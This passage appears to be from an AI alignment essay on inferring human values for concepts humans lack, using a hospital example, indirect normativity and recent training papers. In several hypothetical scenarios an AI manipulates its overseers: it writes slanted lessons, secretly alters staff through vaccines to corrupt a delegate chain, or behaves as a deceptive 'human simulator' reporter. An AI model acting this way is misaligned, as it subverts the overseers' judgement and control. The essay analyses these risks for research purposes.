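Theory gives some support for the matched pairs. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a learner can separate the concepts unique to each of two classes from the rest. In its example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, so a child who compares them can ignore the ocean and attend to the turtle's shell. The proof shows that these concepts can be learned from the data, but doesn't guarantee that a person will learn them.

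The query in step 5 failed in the vaccine case because the patients looked the same to the overseers, who can now tell them apart. Overseers who hold goal A are still indifferent, so they will choose the patient with L at 1 half the time. Goal B gives that patient an advantage of 2 points, so under the logistic rule overseers who hold it will choose that patient with probability 0.88. About ten answers will typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct goal. If the overseers still misread some patients, they will choose less consistently, and the learner should allow for the error rate it measured in step 3.

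### A near-miss that passes the test

An overseer can score high on the sorting test by using the wrong concept. Someone who guesses has only about a 1 in 900 chance of getting 30 or more out of 40 right, so the test easily rules out guessing. But suppose patients with L at 1 usually recover quickly, and speed of recovery matches L in 90% of cases. An overseer who sorts only by speed will get 36 or more right about 63% of the time. If she prefers quick recoveries, she will then choose most of the patients with L at 1, and the designer will wrongly count her answers as support for goal B.

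Teaching the overseer the missing concept runs into the tank problem, with the overseer in place of the classifier. The lessons are her training data, and they fit more than one concept, so she may learn the wrong one.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted to study this kind of mistake. In it, 207 people learned to classify bugs as "good" or "bad" from their body pattern, antennae and wings. The categories followed a rule with exceptions, and three groups of participants met the rule and the exceptions in different orders. Everyone then classified each bug twice without feedback. The researchers invented the categories, so the study doesn't show whether people can learn a machine's concept, but its design can show who has learned only the rule. Three two-valued features give eight possible bugs. If one were an exception,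 a person who knew only the rule would still be right about the other seven.

The hospital's designer can use a remedy from Lee and colleagues, which is to train a network with several output heads, here on the overseers' lessons. This might reveal speed of recovery as a rival to L. The designer could then fill half the sorting test with patients for whom speed and L give different answers, so that someone who sorts by speed would sort exactly 20 of the 40 patients correctly.

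The same contrast helps in the final query:

| Pair of well patients | Overseers who value L | Overseers who value quick recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Differ in L, same speed of recovery | Prefer L at 1 | Choose at random |
| Same L, differ in speed of recovery | Choose at random | Prefer the quicker recovery |
| L at 1 with slow recovery, L at 0 with quick recovery | Prefer L at 1 | Prefer the quicker recovery |

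If overseers value both, the first two rows show how much each counts. The method works only for rival hypotheses that a person or program has thought of. People may rely on a feature that the network never uses, so it's worth asking those who pass to write down what they looked for. The designer can then test whether new people can sort patients using these descriptions.

### Lessons that create the preference

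Even overseers who learn L correctly may also learn to like it. Calling the categories "good" and "bad" was harmless in the bug experiment, but an overseer who learned to call patients with L at 1 "good" would hardly need to think about the final question. A lesson can also steer people more subtly, for instance by using cheerful examples or presenting L as something only experts can appreciate. If an AI with goal B writes the lessons, it will achieve its goal better if the overseers come to value L.

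Some precautions are cheap. The designer can use meaningless labels, balance the examples, and have the lessons written by people who don't know which value of L either goal favours. To measure any steering that remains, the designer can run two experiments:

- **Reverse the slant.** One group of overseers learns from examples in which the patients with L at 1 are the more appealing people, and another group learns from examples in which they are the less appealing. Suppose both groups pass the sorting test, but 70 of 100 people in one group and 35 of 100 in the other then choose the patient with L at 1. The lessons must have caused much of the difference, and the designer can't treat either figure as the overseers' own view of L.
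- **Teach a dummy concept.** A further group learns to recognise something meaningless, such as a faint texture that a program adds to half the scans at random. If these people also come to prefer one kind of patient, then lessons of this type create preferences whatever their subject.

The dummy concept is a control, like the random positions that Schut and colleagues used to train some of their student networks. Their study of grandmasters had no such control.

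If the groups agree, the designer has ruled out only the kinds of steering that differed between them. Every group of overseers spent several hours learning about L, and that alone may have made it seem important. Agreement also doesn't show whether a preference that appears after teaching was there before.

### A translation that fits every known answer

All these lessons depend on a translation between the AI's internal quantities and human words. Suppose the designer decides that L means "reserve of strength", because L is 1 for every patient doctors have judged strong and 0 for every patient they have judged frail. The overseers value strength, so they choose the patients with L at 1. But L may match the doctors' judgments only by accident, in which case the overseers have answered a question about strength rather than about L.

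In logic, a sentence is true under an interpretation if it holds when its terms have the meanings that the interpretation gives them. This kind of truth, called model-theoretic truth, is easy to achieve because you can choose the meanings after seeing the sentences. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians can construct one from ordinary numbers. Similarly, a program that searches for a translation might connect "diamond" to the AI's representation of eggs, then choose meanings for "inside" and "vault" that make all the owner's known answers true.

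A large network makes accidental matches easy to find. If a network has a million internal units, each on or off like a fair coin, and doctors have judged 20 patients strong or frail, on average about one unit will match all 20 judgements by luck. If the translation can combine two units, for example by the rule "exactly one of them is on", there are 500 billion possible pairs, and about 480,000 of them will match. With 40 patients, the expected number of matching pairs falls below one. But applying the rule "an odd number of them are on" to every set of three units still gives about 150,000 matches.

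A translation could therefore seem right and still be wrong if the search was free enough to make almost anything fit. Settling on the translation before testing it on new patients can expose lucky matches. A rule that matched 20 patients by luck will be right for only about half of the next 20.

A translation that adjusts itself to the teacher is much harder to catch. A program could predict what people would say about each new case, then choose an interpretation of the AI's internal state that makes their answer true. It would pass every test that people could grade. Like the human simulator, it would go wrong only when people were mistaken, although in a formal sense it would always be translating what the AI represents.

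Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to penalise bad reporters for how they work, and some of these would apply here too. They also find a counterexample to each:

- **Prefer simple translations.** A translation made to fit should need extra machinery. But the right translation may be complicated as well, if it has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to solid objects, and from those to people in a room.
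- **Prefer translations that work with only one AI.** A correct translation depends on the details of a particular network and should produce gibberish when attached to a different one. A human simulator works with any network that predicts the same video. But a bad reporter could memorise what its own network looks like and deliberately talk nonsense when attached to any other.
- **Compare answers across cases.** If a reporter mentions tampering when it is obvious but not in an almost identical case where it is hidden, people may become suspicious. But a sufficiently capable reporter could make its false answers consistent.

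Another approach is to look inside the AI instead of relying on answers. If L is a reserve of strength, raising L inside the network should make the AI forecast better recovery from surgery. Researchers could also follow L from when it first appears in training, while the network is still fairly simple, and check each later interpretation against the earlier ones. A reporter might learn to interpret networks by imitating human experts, though it would also copy their mistakes. These methods would need much better tools than exist now, and researchers could lose track of L if the network's concepts reorganised suddenly during training.

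When L has no familiar name, it has no ordinary meaning to compare with the AI's forecasts. The designer can instead ask overseers who pass the sorting test to predict how the forecasts will change when an engineer alters L in new cases, provided their lessons didn't show such changes. If the overseers are right much more often than people who haven't had the lessons, an accidental translation is an unlikely explanation.

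## Whether there is a right answer before humans have the concept

Suppose the lessons teach the overseers to recognise L, and nearly all of them then prefer patients with L at 1. It isn't obvious what could have made goal B right before the lessons, when the overseers had never thought about L. The designer might still conclude from their new preference that B was right all along.

This matters most to a designer who can't give the lessons. A learner with even odds on A and B treats the right goal as fixed but unknown. If it isn't fixed, the odds aren't the probability of anything, and looking for better evidence is pointless.

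There might be no fact yet about which goal is right. Alternatively, the overseers' existing values might extend to L by some rule, or the right goal might be the one they would reach after learning about L and thinking it over.

### Values defined over the human's own variables

The argument that there is no right answer yet starts from what values are about. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that a person's values are a function of the latent variables in that person's own model of the world. These are things like trees, cars and other people, which each of us infers from what we observe. Values can't just be about what we see or believe, because we want other people to be happy, not only to look happy to us. They also don't take the complete physical state of the world as their input, because people had values long before they knew about quantum fields.

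Some of these things may not exist. Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to really be happy, so convincing her that they are wouldn't help. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her. Wentworth says talk of her values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model.

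L is in the world but not in the overseers' model, whereas the ghost is in the person's model but not in the world. The overseers' value function takes only H as input and returns 1 for "well" and 0 for "ill", so evaluating it on "well, with L at 1" is a type error.

The function has no input for L, so to get goal A, someone has to discard L before applying the function. The overseers never decided that discarding L was harmless, so its absence from the function doesn't show that L is unimportant or that goal A is right.

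Wentworth himself gives a reason to doubt that people value only what they think about. You can care about the happiness of strangers you will never meet or think about, because your general ideas about people already cover them. If nothing you do affects those strangers, your choices won't reveal that you care. Perhaps the overseers have a general concern that covers L in the same way. If L were a form of suffering, for example, they might already want less of it.

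In that case, though, the overseers would be missing only a word, because they would understand if someone told them that L is a form of suffering. The no-fact view is most plausible for a variable that falls under none of their existing concerns, and L is supposed to be that kind of variable.

### When a new possibility appears

Economists have a theory of what happens to preferences when someone discovers a possibility they had never considered. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules possibilities out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models the opposite case, in which the set of possibilities grows. One of its examples is syphilis, which was a new consequence of sex for Europeans after Columbus's voyages.

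They build the possible states of the world from the acts a person thinks she can choose and the consequences she thinks they can have. Each state assigns one consequence to every act. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient or wait, and thinks the patient will either recover or stay ill. She has four states: the patient recovers either way, only if she treats him, only if she waits, or not at all. If she then discovers that patients can also go deaf, each of the two acts has three possible consequences, so she has nine states.

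Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery doesn't change how the doctor ranks gambles over the old consequences, or how she ranks acts that differ only in the old states. They prove that the old states must then keep their relative probabilities. Suppose she gave the four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and now gives the new states a total of 0.1. The old probabilities shrink to 0.36, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.18, and the first state is still four-thirds as likely as the second. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed for discoveries that rule out some old states.

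The theory leaves open how probable the new states are, as Karni and Vierø acknowledge, and also how bad deafness is. The doctor's new utility function has to agree with her old one about recovery and illness, but it can give deafness any value, so she has to form that preference herself.

The theory needs some adapting to fit L, because deafness is a third outcome alongside the old two, whereas L splits each old outcome in half. Suppose the overseers come to see the old outcome "well" as an even gamble between L at 1 and L at 0, and "ill" likewise, and keep their old values for both gambles. Their new utility function u must then satisfy

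½u(well, L = 1) + ½u(well, L = 0) = 1

½u(ill, L = 1) + ½u(ill, L = 0) = 0.

Goal A satisfies both equations with values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and Goal B satisfies them with 2, 0, 1 and −1. With four unknowns and two equations, infinitely many other goals fit too. Earlier, the belief matrix left the same gap in what a learner could find out from the overseers' answers. Here the gap is in the overseers' old preferences themselves, which don't include a judgment about L.

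Humans could have a view about unknown things in general. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and who assign those things a utility in advance. An overseer who dreads surprises may already have an attitude of this kind, and it would be a fact about her values today. But it can't favour B over A, because L at 1 and L at 0 are equally unimaginable to her.

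### Two switches and no adequate reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) prove in *Expectation Alignment* that when a person and a robot model the world differently, there may be no reward function adequate in both models. This seems to give the no-fact view stronger support.

In their framework, the person starts with expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states, such as "never enter the unsafe state". She accepts a reward function if every plan she thinks the robot would choose under it meets those expectations in her own model. The reward function is misspecified if some plan that is optimal in the robot's model violates one of those expectations.

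The proof of the theorem uses a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person is mistaken about which is which. Any reward she would accept makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, which takes it to the unsafe state. She would reject any reward that makes the robot press the other switch, because in her model that switch leads to the unsafe state.

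This example depends on what the person can reward. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's set-up, the robot earns rewards for taking actions in states, and it can't act once it reaches an end state, so the person can only reward pressing a switch. If she could give a point for arriving safely, the same reward would work in both models.

The example also involves a mistaken belief rather than a missing concept, and the person in it obviously wants the robot to end up safe. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that expectations carry over between the two models even when rewards don't. So the theorem shows that "what is the true reward?" can be a bad question even when there is a right answer about what someone wants.

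Their framework also covers a human model that is coarser than the robot's, as long as every human state corresponds to at least one robot state. The hospital is such a case. If the overseers expect at least 80% of patients to be well, the treatment that leaves only 60% well is unacceptable. Plan X (90% well, L at 0) and plan Y (80% well, L at 1) are both acceptable, and the expectation gives no reason to prefer either value of L.

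### Carrying the old values over by a rule

People have kept their values through changes of ontology before. For example, they still valued warm houses after they learned that heat is the motion of molecules. Perhaps there is a general rule for extending old values to a new model of the world, and the right goal is the one that rule gives.

The best-known proposal is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that understands classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms. The original goal may then not be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

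His rule uses a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The map can return probabilities, so the value of a new state y is an average of old values U(x):

new value of y = Σ φ(x | y) U(x), summed over old states x.

De Blanc chooses φ and a map in the other direction, which needn't be an exact inverse, to make the two models match as closely as possible. If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate back, you should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the translated states should lead to the same observations. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total.

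De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of his program matched each new end with the same old end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle square with each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore has a value of 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the new middle square would have been worth about 0.5.

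For the hospital, the natural map drops L, which gives goal A. No choice of φ can give goal B, because the rule averages old values, which range from 0 to 1. B assigns 2 to a well patient with L at 1 and −1 to an ill patient with L at 0. Under this rule, nothing we discover can be better than the best thing we already knew about, or worse than the worst. For example, someone whose old model contained only comfort and mild hunger would have to rate torture as no worse than mild hunger.

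The choice of φ is also partly arbitrary. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and his program found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change would improve. A different measure of mismatch, or more weight on observations than on actions, could produce a different map and so a different goal.

A deeper difficulty is that he requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone labels the states. Suppose the old model contains a real diamond and a flawless fake that behave identically. If the owner cares which one she has, the rule can't help her, because a map that swaps the diamond with the fake gets the same score as one that doesn't.

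Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives the idea of a rule more limited support. If health is a natural latent in the overseers' model, they could be confident that a new science that met the theorem's conditions could still represent what they value. But the guarantee is about H and doesn't settle what L is worth.

### Where the information about values comes from

Any rule that gives a verdict on L raises a puzzle. A hypothetical program learns from a finite set of factual yes-or-no answers, such as whether particular patients are healthy. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it always correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside its training set. We could add that case to the training set and run the program again. If both guarantees held every time, the set would keep growing and might eventually include cases that depend on concepts no human has.

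But extending a concept to strange cases often requires knowing what people want it for. Suppose a plan turns a diamond into its exact mirror image, down to the arrangement of the atoms. The owner still has her diamond. Now suppose surgery does the same to a dog. Its organs look normal, but its molecules have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth, so it starves. This difference matters because of what we value in diamonds and in dogs. If the program learned only from factual answers, it is unclear where it got this information about values.

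Rerunning the program can't create information, so its conclusions must already follow from the original answers and the assumptions built into it. The answers carry some information about values, because people chose which questions to ask and which categories to use. We have the word "healthy" partly because we care whether animals thrive, so the answers might contain enough information to settle the case of the dog.

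They fit A and B equally well, so they can't settle the case of L. A program that decides between the goals must therefore be relying on its assumptions. De Blanc's rule excludes B because he allowed only averages of old values. The developers can't supply the answer directly through training either, because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, a training objective can't depend directly on variables that are latent for the developers.

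A program that declined to answer every unfamiliar question would be too cautious, because it would stop even when a diamond was just in a new corner of the vault. Knowing which kinds of novelty matter again requires knowledge of values. None of this proves that such a program is impossible, but anyone who claims to have one should be able to say which assumption settles the new cases.

### What the overseers would conclude

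Christiano and colleagues mention an alien life form whose moral worth may be beyond our present concepts. This case is a problem for both the no-fact view and de Blanc's rule. Suppose miners find such creatures next year and want to clear them away. On the no-fact view, there is no right answer until we have the concepts, so the miners can't be making a moral mistake. Under de Blanc's rule, the answer depends on whether the creatures behave more like animals or more like crystals. Yet it seems reasonable to worry that the miners would be doing something terrible that we would recognise only later.

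This worry makes sense if the right answer is what we would conclude after learning enough and thinking carefully. On this view, goal B is right today if the overseers would come to value L as B does, even though none of them has thought about L. A long sum likewise has an answer before anyone works it out. Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they leave such questions to people's wiser later selves.

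One objection is that people might reach different conclusions depending on what they learn and in what order. Overseers who first encounter L in patients recovering from surgery might see it as a kind of strength and interpret everything they learn later accordingly. Others might first encounter it in dying patients and come to dread it. If both groups think carefully and still disagree, "what the overseers would conclude" doesn't specify a single goal.

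Christiano and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world shows you a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, after what seems like normal reflection, you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You can look back over those years without finding anything wrong.

They again reply by comparing what happened with alternatives that looked equally good beforehand, in this case the other advertisements you might have seen. Almost all the possible versions of you who saw a different advertisement think that a world full of paperclips would be pretty bad, so the version who disagrees was probably manipulated. You can discount that version's conclusion without knowing how the advertisement worked.

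The same reply could work for L. Suppose 100 ways to teach it seem equally good to the overseers beforehand. If 97 of them lead people to goal A and three lead to goal B, it is reasonable to count A as the overseers' considered view.

But suppose 52 of the 100 courses lead to A and 48 to B. A simple vote favours A, and so plan X. Averaging the two goals in those proportions gives H + 0.96(L − 0.5), under which plan X is worth 0.42 and plan Y 1.28. The average favours Y because people with goal A only slightly prefer X, while people with goal B strongly prefer Y. The average would favour Y even if only 6 courses led to B. But nobody holds the averaged goal after any of the courses. An appeal to reflection therefore still needs a rule for combining different conclusions, and the choice of rule can determine which plan is chosen.

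Averaging also fails if most ways of learning are bad, just as it failed for the atmosphere when most mixtures of gases would drive people mad. Christiano and colleagues' preference for historically normal conditions is hard to apply to L itself but can still guide how people learn about L. The overseers could study at an ordinary pace, sleep on what they have learned, and argue with colleagues who disagree.

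The reflective view has more trouble if L is too intricate for any human to learn. Someone would have to alter the overseers' minds before they could judge L, and it isn't clear that their conclusions after the change would still count as the overseers' own. If they wouldn't, the reflective view also implies that there is no fact about which goal is right.

If people can learn L, a designer can gather some evidence about whether reflection leads to a definite answer. Several groups could study the same material in different orders and then meet to discuss it. If they disagree at first but come to agree as each learns what the others noticed, the order probably mattered only because their knowledge was incomplete. Agreement wouldn't be conclusive, since all the groups might share a bias. If they still disagree when they all know the same things, the overseers' values may not settle how much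 L matters. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, and the groups' discussions would be a direct record of this.

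## Asking whom the human would trust to decide

The hospital overseers may never learn L, or they may learn it and still disagree about what it is worth. But they can say today who should decide about things in patients that nobody here understands, if someone has to. They would be choosing between people, and they know a good deal about what makes a person's judgement trustworthy.

Researchers call this approach indirect normativity, a term that Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Instead of writing down what is good, the designer writes down a procedure for finding out. *Indirect decision theory*, a short essay on Arbital, gives a simple version, in which the value of a world w is

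U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

Christiano thought his 2012 version was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without any caveats, though he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

### A chain of delegates

Christiano and colleagues later described a step-by-step version. It assumes that narrow elicitation works, so the AI honestly answers any question people already understand about its forecasts. They offer it as a sketch of how such answers could guide a powerful AI and don't claim it is precise or even desirable.

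1. **Judge the next 24 hours.** A person looks at the AI's forecasts of what could happen to her by tomorrow and asks about them. Has she eaten? Is she hurt? Is the woman on the camera really her?
2. **Choose a delegate.** Each action the AI might take leads to a slightly different version of her tomorrow, and she picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. If she misses a meal when the AI leaves the door unlocked and gets fed when it locks the door, she will probably pick the second version. She can also pick somebody else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.
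3. **Repeat.** That delegate picks the next one from the same set of possible futures, and so on many times. The later delegates don't exist yet, so the AI predicts what they would say.
4. **Ask the last delegate.** The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

Each delegate looks at a single short step and decides how much she likes it. No one tries to calculate the long-run results of trusting one person over another. If each delegate is a little wiser than the one before, the last may have well-founded opinions about things the first could not understand.

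Because the future is uncertain, a person would be choosing between probability distributions over delegates, so the procedure needs a rule for combining the delegates' views. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone can find a suitable rule but don't give one. They also note that a spread of delegates may be safer than a single favourite, because the candidate who looks best out of a huge number may be unusually likely to choose badly.

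### The hospital's delegates

Suppose the AI can arrange the rota so that tomorrow's overseers are either rested or at the end of a double shift. Today's overseers will choose the rested ones. The rested overseers may prefer to hand over to colleagues who have spent a month studying the scans, and those colleagues may prefer to hand over to a group that includes people who can recognise L. After ten years of such handovers, the last group compares plan X (90% well, L at 0) with plan Y (80% well, L at 1) and says which is better.

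The learner can't tell from the overseers' choice of delegates whether goal A or goal B is right. People prefer rested colleagues under either goal, so the answer is equally probable under both and the odds stay even.

A and B both have the form H + 2k(L − 0.5), with k = 0 for A and k = 1 for B. The AI had been trying to infer k from the overseers' present values. Once the overseers have named their delegates, k is whatever number the last delegates would choose, so the AI must either predict that number or wait for it.

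A good prediction of what the delegates will say would separate A from B today, but it would come from the AI's own knowledge of people and of L, and nobody could check it until the delegates existed. If the AI has no idea what they will say, it still gives the two goals even odds. Asking the human whom to trust has only postponed the choice between A and B and left it to delegates who are better placed to make it.

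### What has to go right while everyone waits

Christiano and colleagues say the proposal is reasonable only under certain assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources and keeps options open. People must accept a future in which AI systems attend to the basics, by today's moral standards, and otherwise wait for later humans to work out what is good. The AI must be capable of basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say, and the people in the chain must be basically reasonable.

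Competition could break the first of these. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could gain similar influence with an analogous strategy. If so, people can let their AI compete for them while they think. In the discussion, Wei Dai objects that people make many mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, so an AI that defers to those mistakes will fall behind an AI that doesn't defer to anyone. Christiano replies that the AI should serve a broad wish such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and needn't follow every bad business idea. But he shares the worry that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

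Waiting may also lose a lot of value. While the delegates deliberate, the hospital can use the treatment that leaves 90% of patients well and doesn't change L, which is worth 0.9 under both goals. If A is right, nothing is lost. If B is right, plan Y would have been worth 1.8, so each patient loses 0.9. At a thousand patients a year for ten years, the loss is 9,000 points, where making one ill patient well is worth 1 point. If k is 100, the loss is about a million. Doctors will recover some of this only if they can still change L in the same patients later.

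The assumption about prediction is weaker than it sounds, because Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to foresee the opinions of distant humans in any detail. The AI has to keep people safe, acquire influence on their behalf, and hand that influence over once they know what they want. Even with a crude model of people, it can predict that they would be unhappy to lose control of their future. An unaligned AI would also have to reason about a long chain, since it must gather resources for future copies of itself to use.

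This is a good answer for choices that can wait. For urgent choices about L, the AI needs to know what the delegates would think of L itself, and it can't work that out from people's dislike of losing power. The comparison with an unaligned AI doesn't help either, because such an AI can compete without knowing what people would come to think of L.

The chain of people can go wrong even if the AI does its part. If each daily handover carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that no later delegate corrects, the chain has a 69% chance of lasting a year without such a mistake and less than a 3% chance of lasting ten. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life depends on the same "bucket brigade", because what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow, and they rely on that person to carry on sensibly. They add that people can be just as cautious with an AI's help as without it.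 This shows that delegation needn't add a new danger, but not that the chain leads to a good outcome, which Christiano and colleagues say is not at all clear.

In the 2019 discussion, Christiano also grants that any particular process of reflection could fail to capture what a person wants. For example, her reflective self might be selfish and opposed to her present values. He still considers reflection the best available mechanism, because any better method could become part of the process.

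### When L changes the delegates

An AI could also corrupt the chain deliberately, and a variable that nobody understands would be a convenient means.

Suppose L affects how people think as well as what happens to patients. After ten years of careful thought, people with L at 1 endorse goal B nine times out of ten, compared with one time out of ten for people with L at 0. On any single day, an observer couldn't tell the two groups apart and would put any difference in what they say down to chance. An AI with goal B could set L to 1 in its overseers by adding something to the staff's annual vaccination. The overseers would pass every 24-hour check, and ten years later they would probably endorse goal B.

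Christiano and colleagues describe similar cases, such as a clever acquaintance who talks someone into a position she wouldn't really endorse, or a virus that slowly changes her values with few visible symptoms. Narrow elicitation wouldn't expose these cases, because an honest AI may attribute them to chance.

Their defence relies on manipulation being rare by default. Manipulation happens only when someone chooses an action very carefully for its effect, so most other actions they could have taken would not have had that effect.

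If an advertisement turns its viewer into a maker of paperclips, his later self approves of the result, so asking that self gives the AI no reason to warn anyone. The AI does get a reason from averaging the answers of all the people he might have become after seeing other advertisements.

Suppose a man sees one of 1,000 possible advertisements. If he sees any of 999 of them, he will rate a future full of paperclips at −10, but if he sees the remaining one, he will rate it at 100. If the AI consults only the version of him who saw that one, the paperclip future scores 100. The average over all 1,000 versions of him is −9.89, so an AI that used the average would reject the paperclips.

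As with the different courses on L, a few strong preferences can still change the average a lot. If the marketer could produce a fanatic who rates the paperclip future at 10,000, the average would rise to just above zero. Christiano and colleagues say that formalizing the idea "presents a ton of complications", and they call it only their current best guess.

The same calculation, applied to the hospital, shows what averaging can do about L. Suppose 100 vaccines seem equally good to the overseers, but one of them sets L to 1.

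| L among overseers who get the other 99 vaccines | Chance of endorsing B after the chosen vaccine | Chance averaged over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in everyone | 90% | 10.8% |
| 1 in half of them | 90% | 50.4% |

The first row resembles the advertisement. One vaccine leads to a peculiar conclusion, and averaging almost removes its influence. In the second row, the overseers resemble their patients, half of whom have L at 1 anyway. Averaging again cancels nearly all of the AI's interference, but the result is close to a tie, and which side each person takes depends mostly on a variable that nobody chose or can see. No one arranged this, so it isn't manipulation, but it is hard to see why anyone should treat the result as the overseers' considered view of L.

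Manipulation may not always be rare, either. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short note on an abandoned idea for controlling AI, distinguishes an "engineered fanatic", who holds a particular set of values, from a "yes-man", who agrees to whatever the AI suggests. An AI would want a fanatic only for certain goals, but a yes-man would be useful for many different goals. If most plans would make the overseers a little more compliant, the average delegate will be compliant too.

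A partial remedy is to separate the people who evaluate a future from the people who live in it. Christiano and colleagues warn that otherwise it might be much easier for an AI to make its future judges delighted with anything than to do something they would value. If a delegate in one possible future instead evaluates a forecast of another, making the second future's inhabitants easy to please doesn't improve that future's score. The hospital could have delegates who never received the suspicious vaccine judge the futures in which others did, but those delegates would have their own values of L.

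### Futures that never happen

Averaging requires the AI to say what would have happened after actions that nobody took. This is manageable for the AI's own actions, because an AI that plans by comparing many actions already predicts their results. Christiano and colleagues are less sure about the more elaborate questions that repeated delegation needs, such as "How would I answer this next week if you did one thing now and another thing tomorrow?" They think it may be reasonable to ask these questions, but only because any AI that plans far ahead must consider them at least implicitly.

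The difficulty grows when other agents are choosing too. To protect the viewer from the marketer, the AI has to consider the other advertisements the marketer could have made, and so model how the marketer chooses. An AI less capable than the marketer may know only in the abstract that someone is probably trying to manipulate the viewer. Christiano and colleagues hope the same abstract reasoning would tell it roughly what would have happened otherwise, but call this "plausible but far from certain". They say counterfactuals may well remain an open problem even after someone has solved narrow elicitation. They know of no other approach to alignment that needs counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they can't tell whether existing work on them will help.

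*Indirect decision theory* has a related gap. The AI should choose the action a that gives the highest expected U(w), supposing that it does a, but the essay explicitly leaves open how to interpret that supposition. It suggests delegating that question too.

The hospital's designer can at least check whether L affects the delegates' verdicts. The disagreement between A and B already singles out L, so an engineer can rerun the AI's forecast of the deliberations with the delegates' L held at 0, and again with it held at 1, without understanding what L is. If the predicted verdicts match, L doesn't affect them, as far as the AI can foresee. If they differ as sharply as in the example, the overseers should learn this before they choose any delegates, because they would also have to decide whether the delegates should have L at 0 or at 1, and they have no way to do that.

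### Training towards a better evaluator

No one has built the whole chain, but some researchers have tried to train AI systems towards the judgement of a better evaluator than the one giving the feedback. A first link would need roughly this kind of training.

*RLHS* (2025) changes when people give feedback. In ordinary RLHF, someone often rates an interaction as soon as it ends, and the rating depends on how she expects things to turn out. An AI can raise its rating by making her overly optimistic. Under RLHS, the evaluator first sees a simulation of what happens later. In the paper's theoretical analysis, this hindsight generally reduces misalignment.

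In the hospital, this evaluator would have more information than the original overseer, because she would know which patients fell ill ten years after treatment. She would judge the illness correctly. But she would have the same concepts as the overseer, so two patients with the same later health would look identical to her, and she still could not distinguish A from B.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, leave the flawed feedback as it is and describe its flaws to the model. Each training example has a label describing the kind of evaluator judging the response. When people later use the model, the label describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned how its behaviour should depend on the evaluator and will extend the pattern to this better evaluator.

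The first of two experiments trained a small language model on politically slanted answers, each with one of four labels from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then tested it with the new label "unbiased". In the second, the model had to judge whether someone's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and an evaluator gave it a reward of s for approving a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting it. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, defined as s as a percentage of its maximum. Training used labels from 33% to 100%, and the test used 0%. Both experiments compared the method with training without labels and training with shuffled labels.

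| Result | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed on political prompts | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| False-positive rate on sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels clearly helped in both cases. But in the political case they restored less than half of the even-handedness that the slanted data had destroyed, and the model that graded the results came from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers. In the arithmetic experiment, six of nine training runs learned to use the label and three did not, so the averages obscure two very different outcomes.

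The arithmetic test is also easier than it may seem. During training, s ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Whenever it was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than approving it, so about half the training examples rewarded honesty, and the label identified which half. For a model that couldn't see the labels, approving and rejecting wrong answers would earn the same reward on average. The test at 0% therefore required the model to extend a pattern from training examples that already rewarded honesty.

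The stronger evaluators in these experiments are less partisan or less suggestible than the ones in training, but they have no additional concepts or information. Harris and colleagues suggest that the method could draw out what a model knows about an ideal evaluator, but neither experiment tests whether a model can represent an evaluator who understands something that humans don't.

They also raise an objection that would apply especially strongly to such an evaluator. A model may interpret each label as a clue to the real process that produced its rewards, and discount a description of an evaluator who has never existed. They think the model will take hypothetical evaluators seriously to some extent, but they are uncertain.

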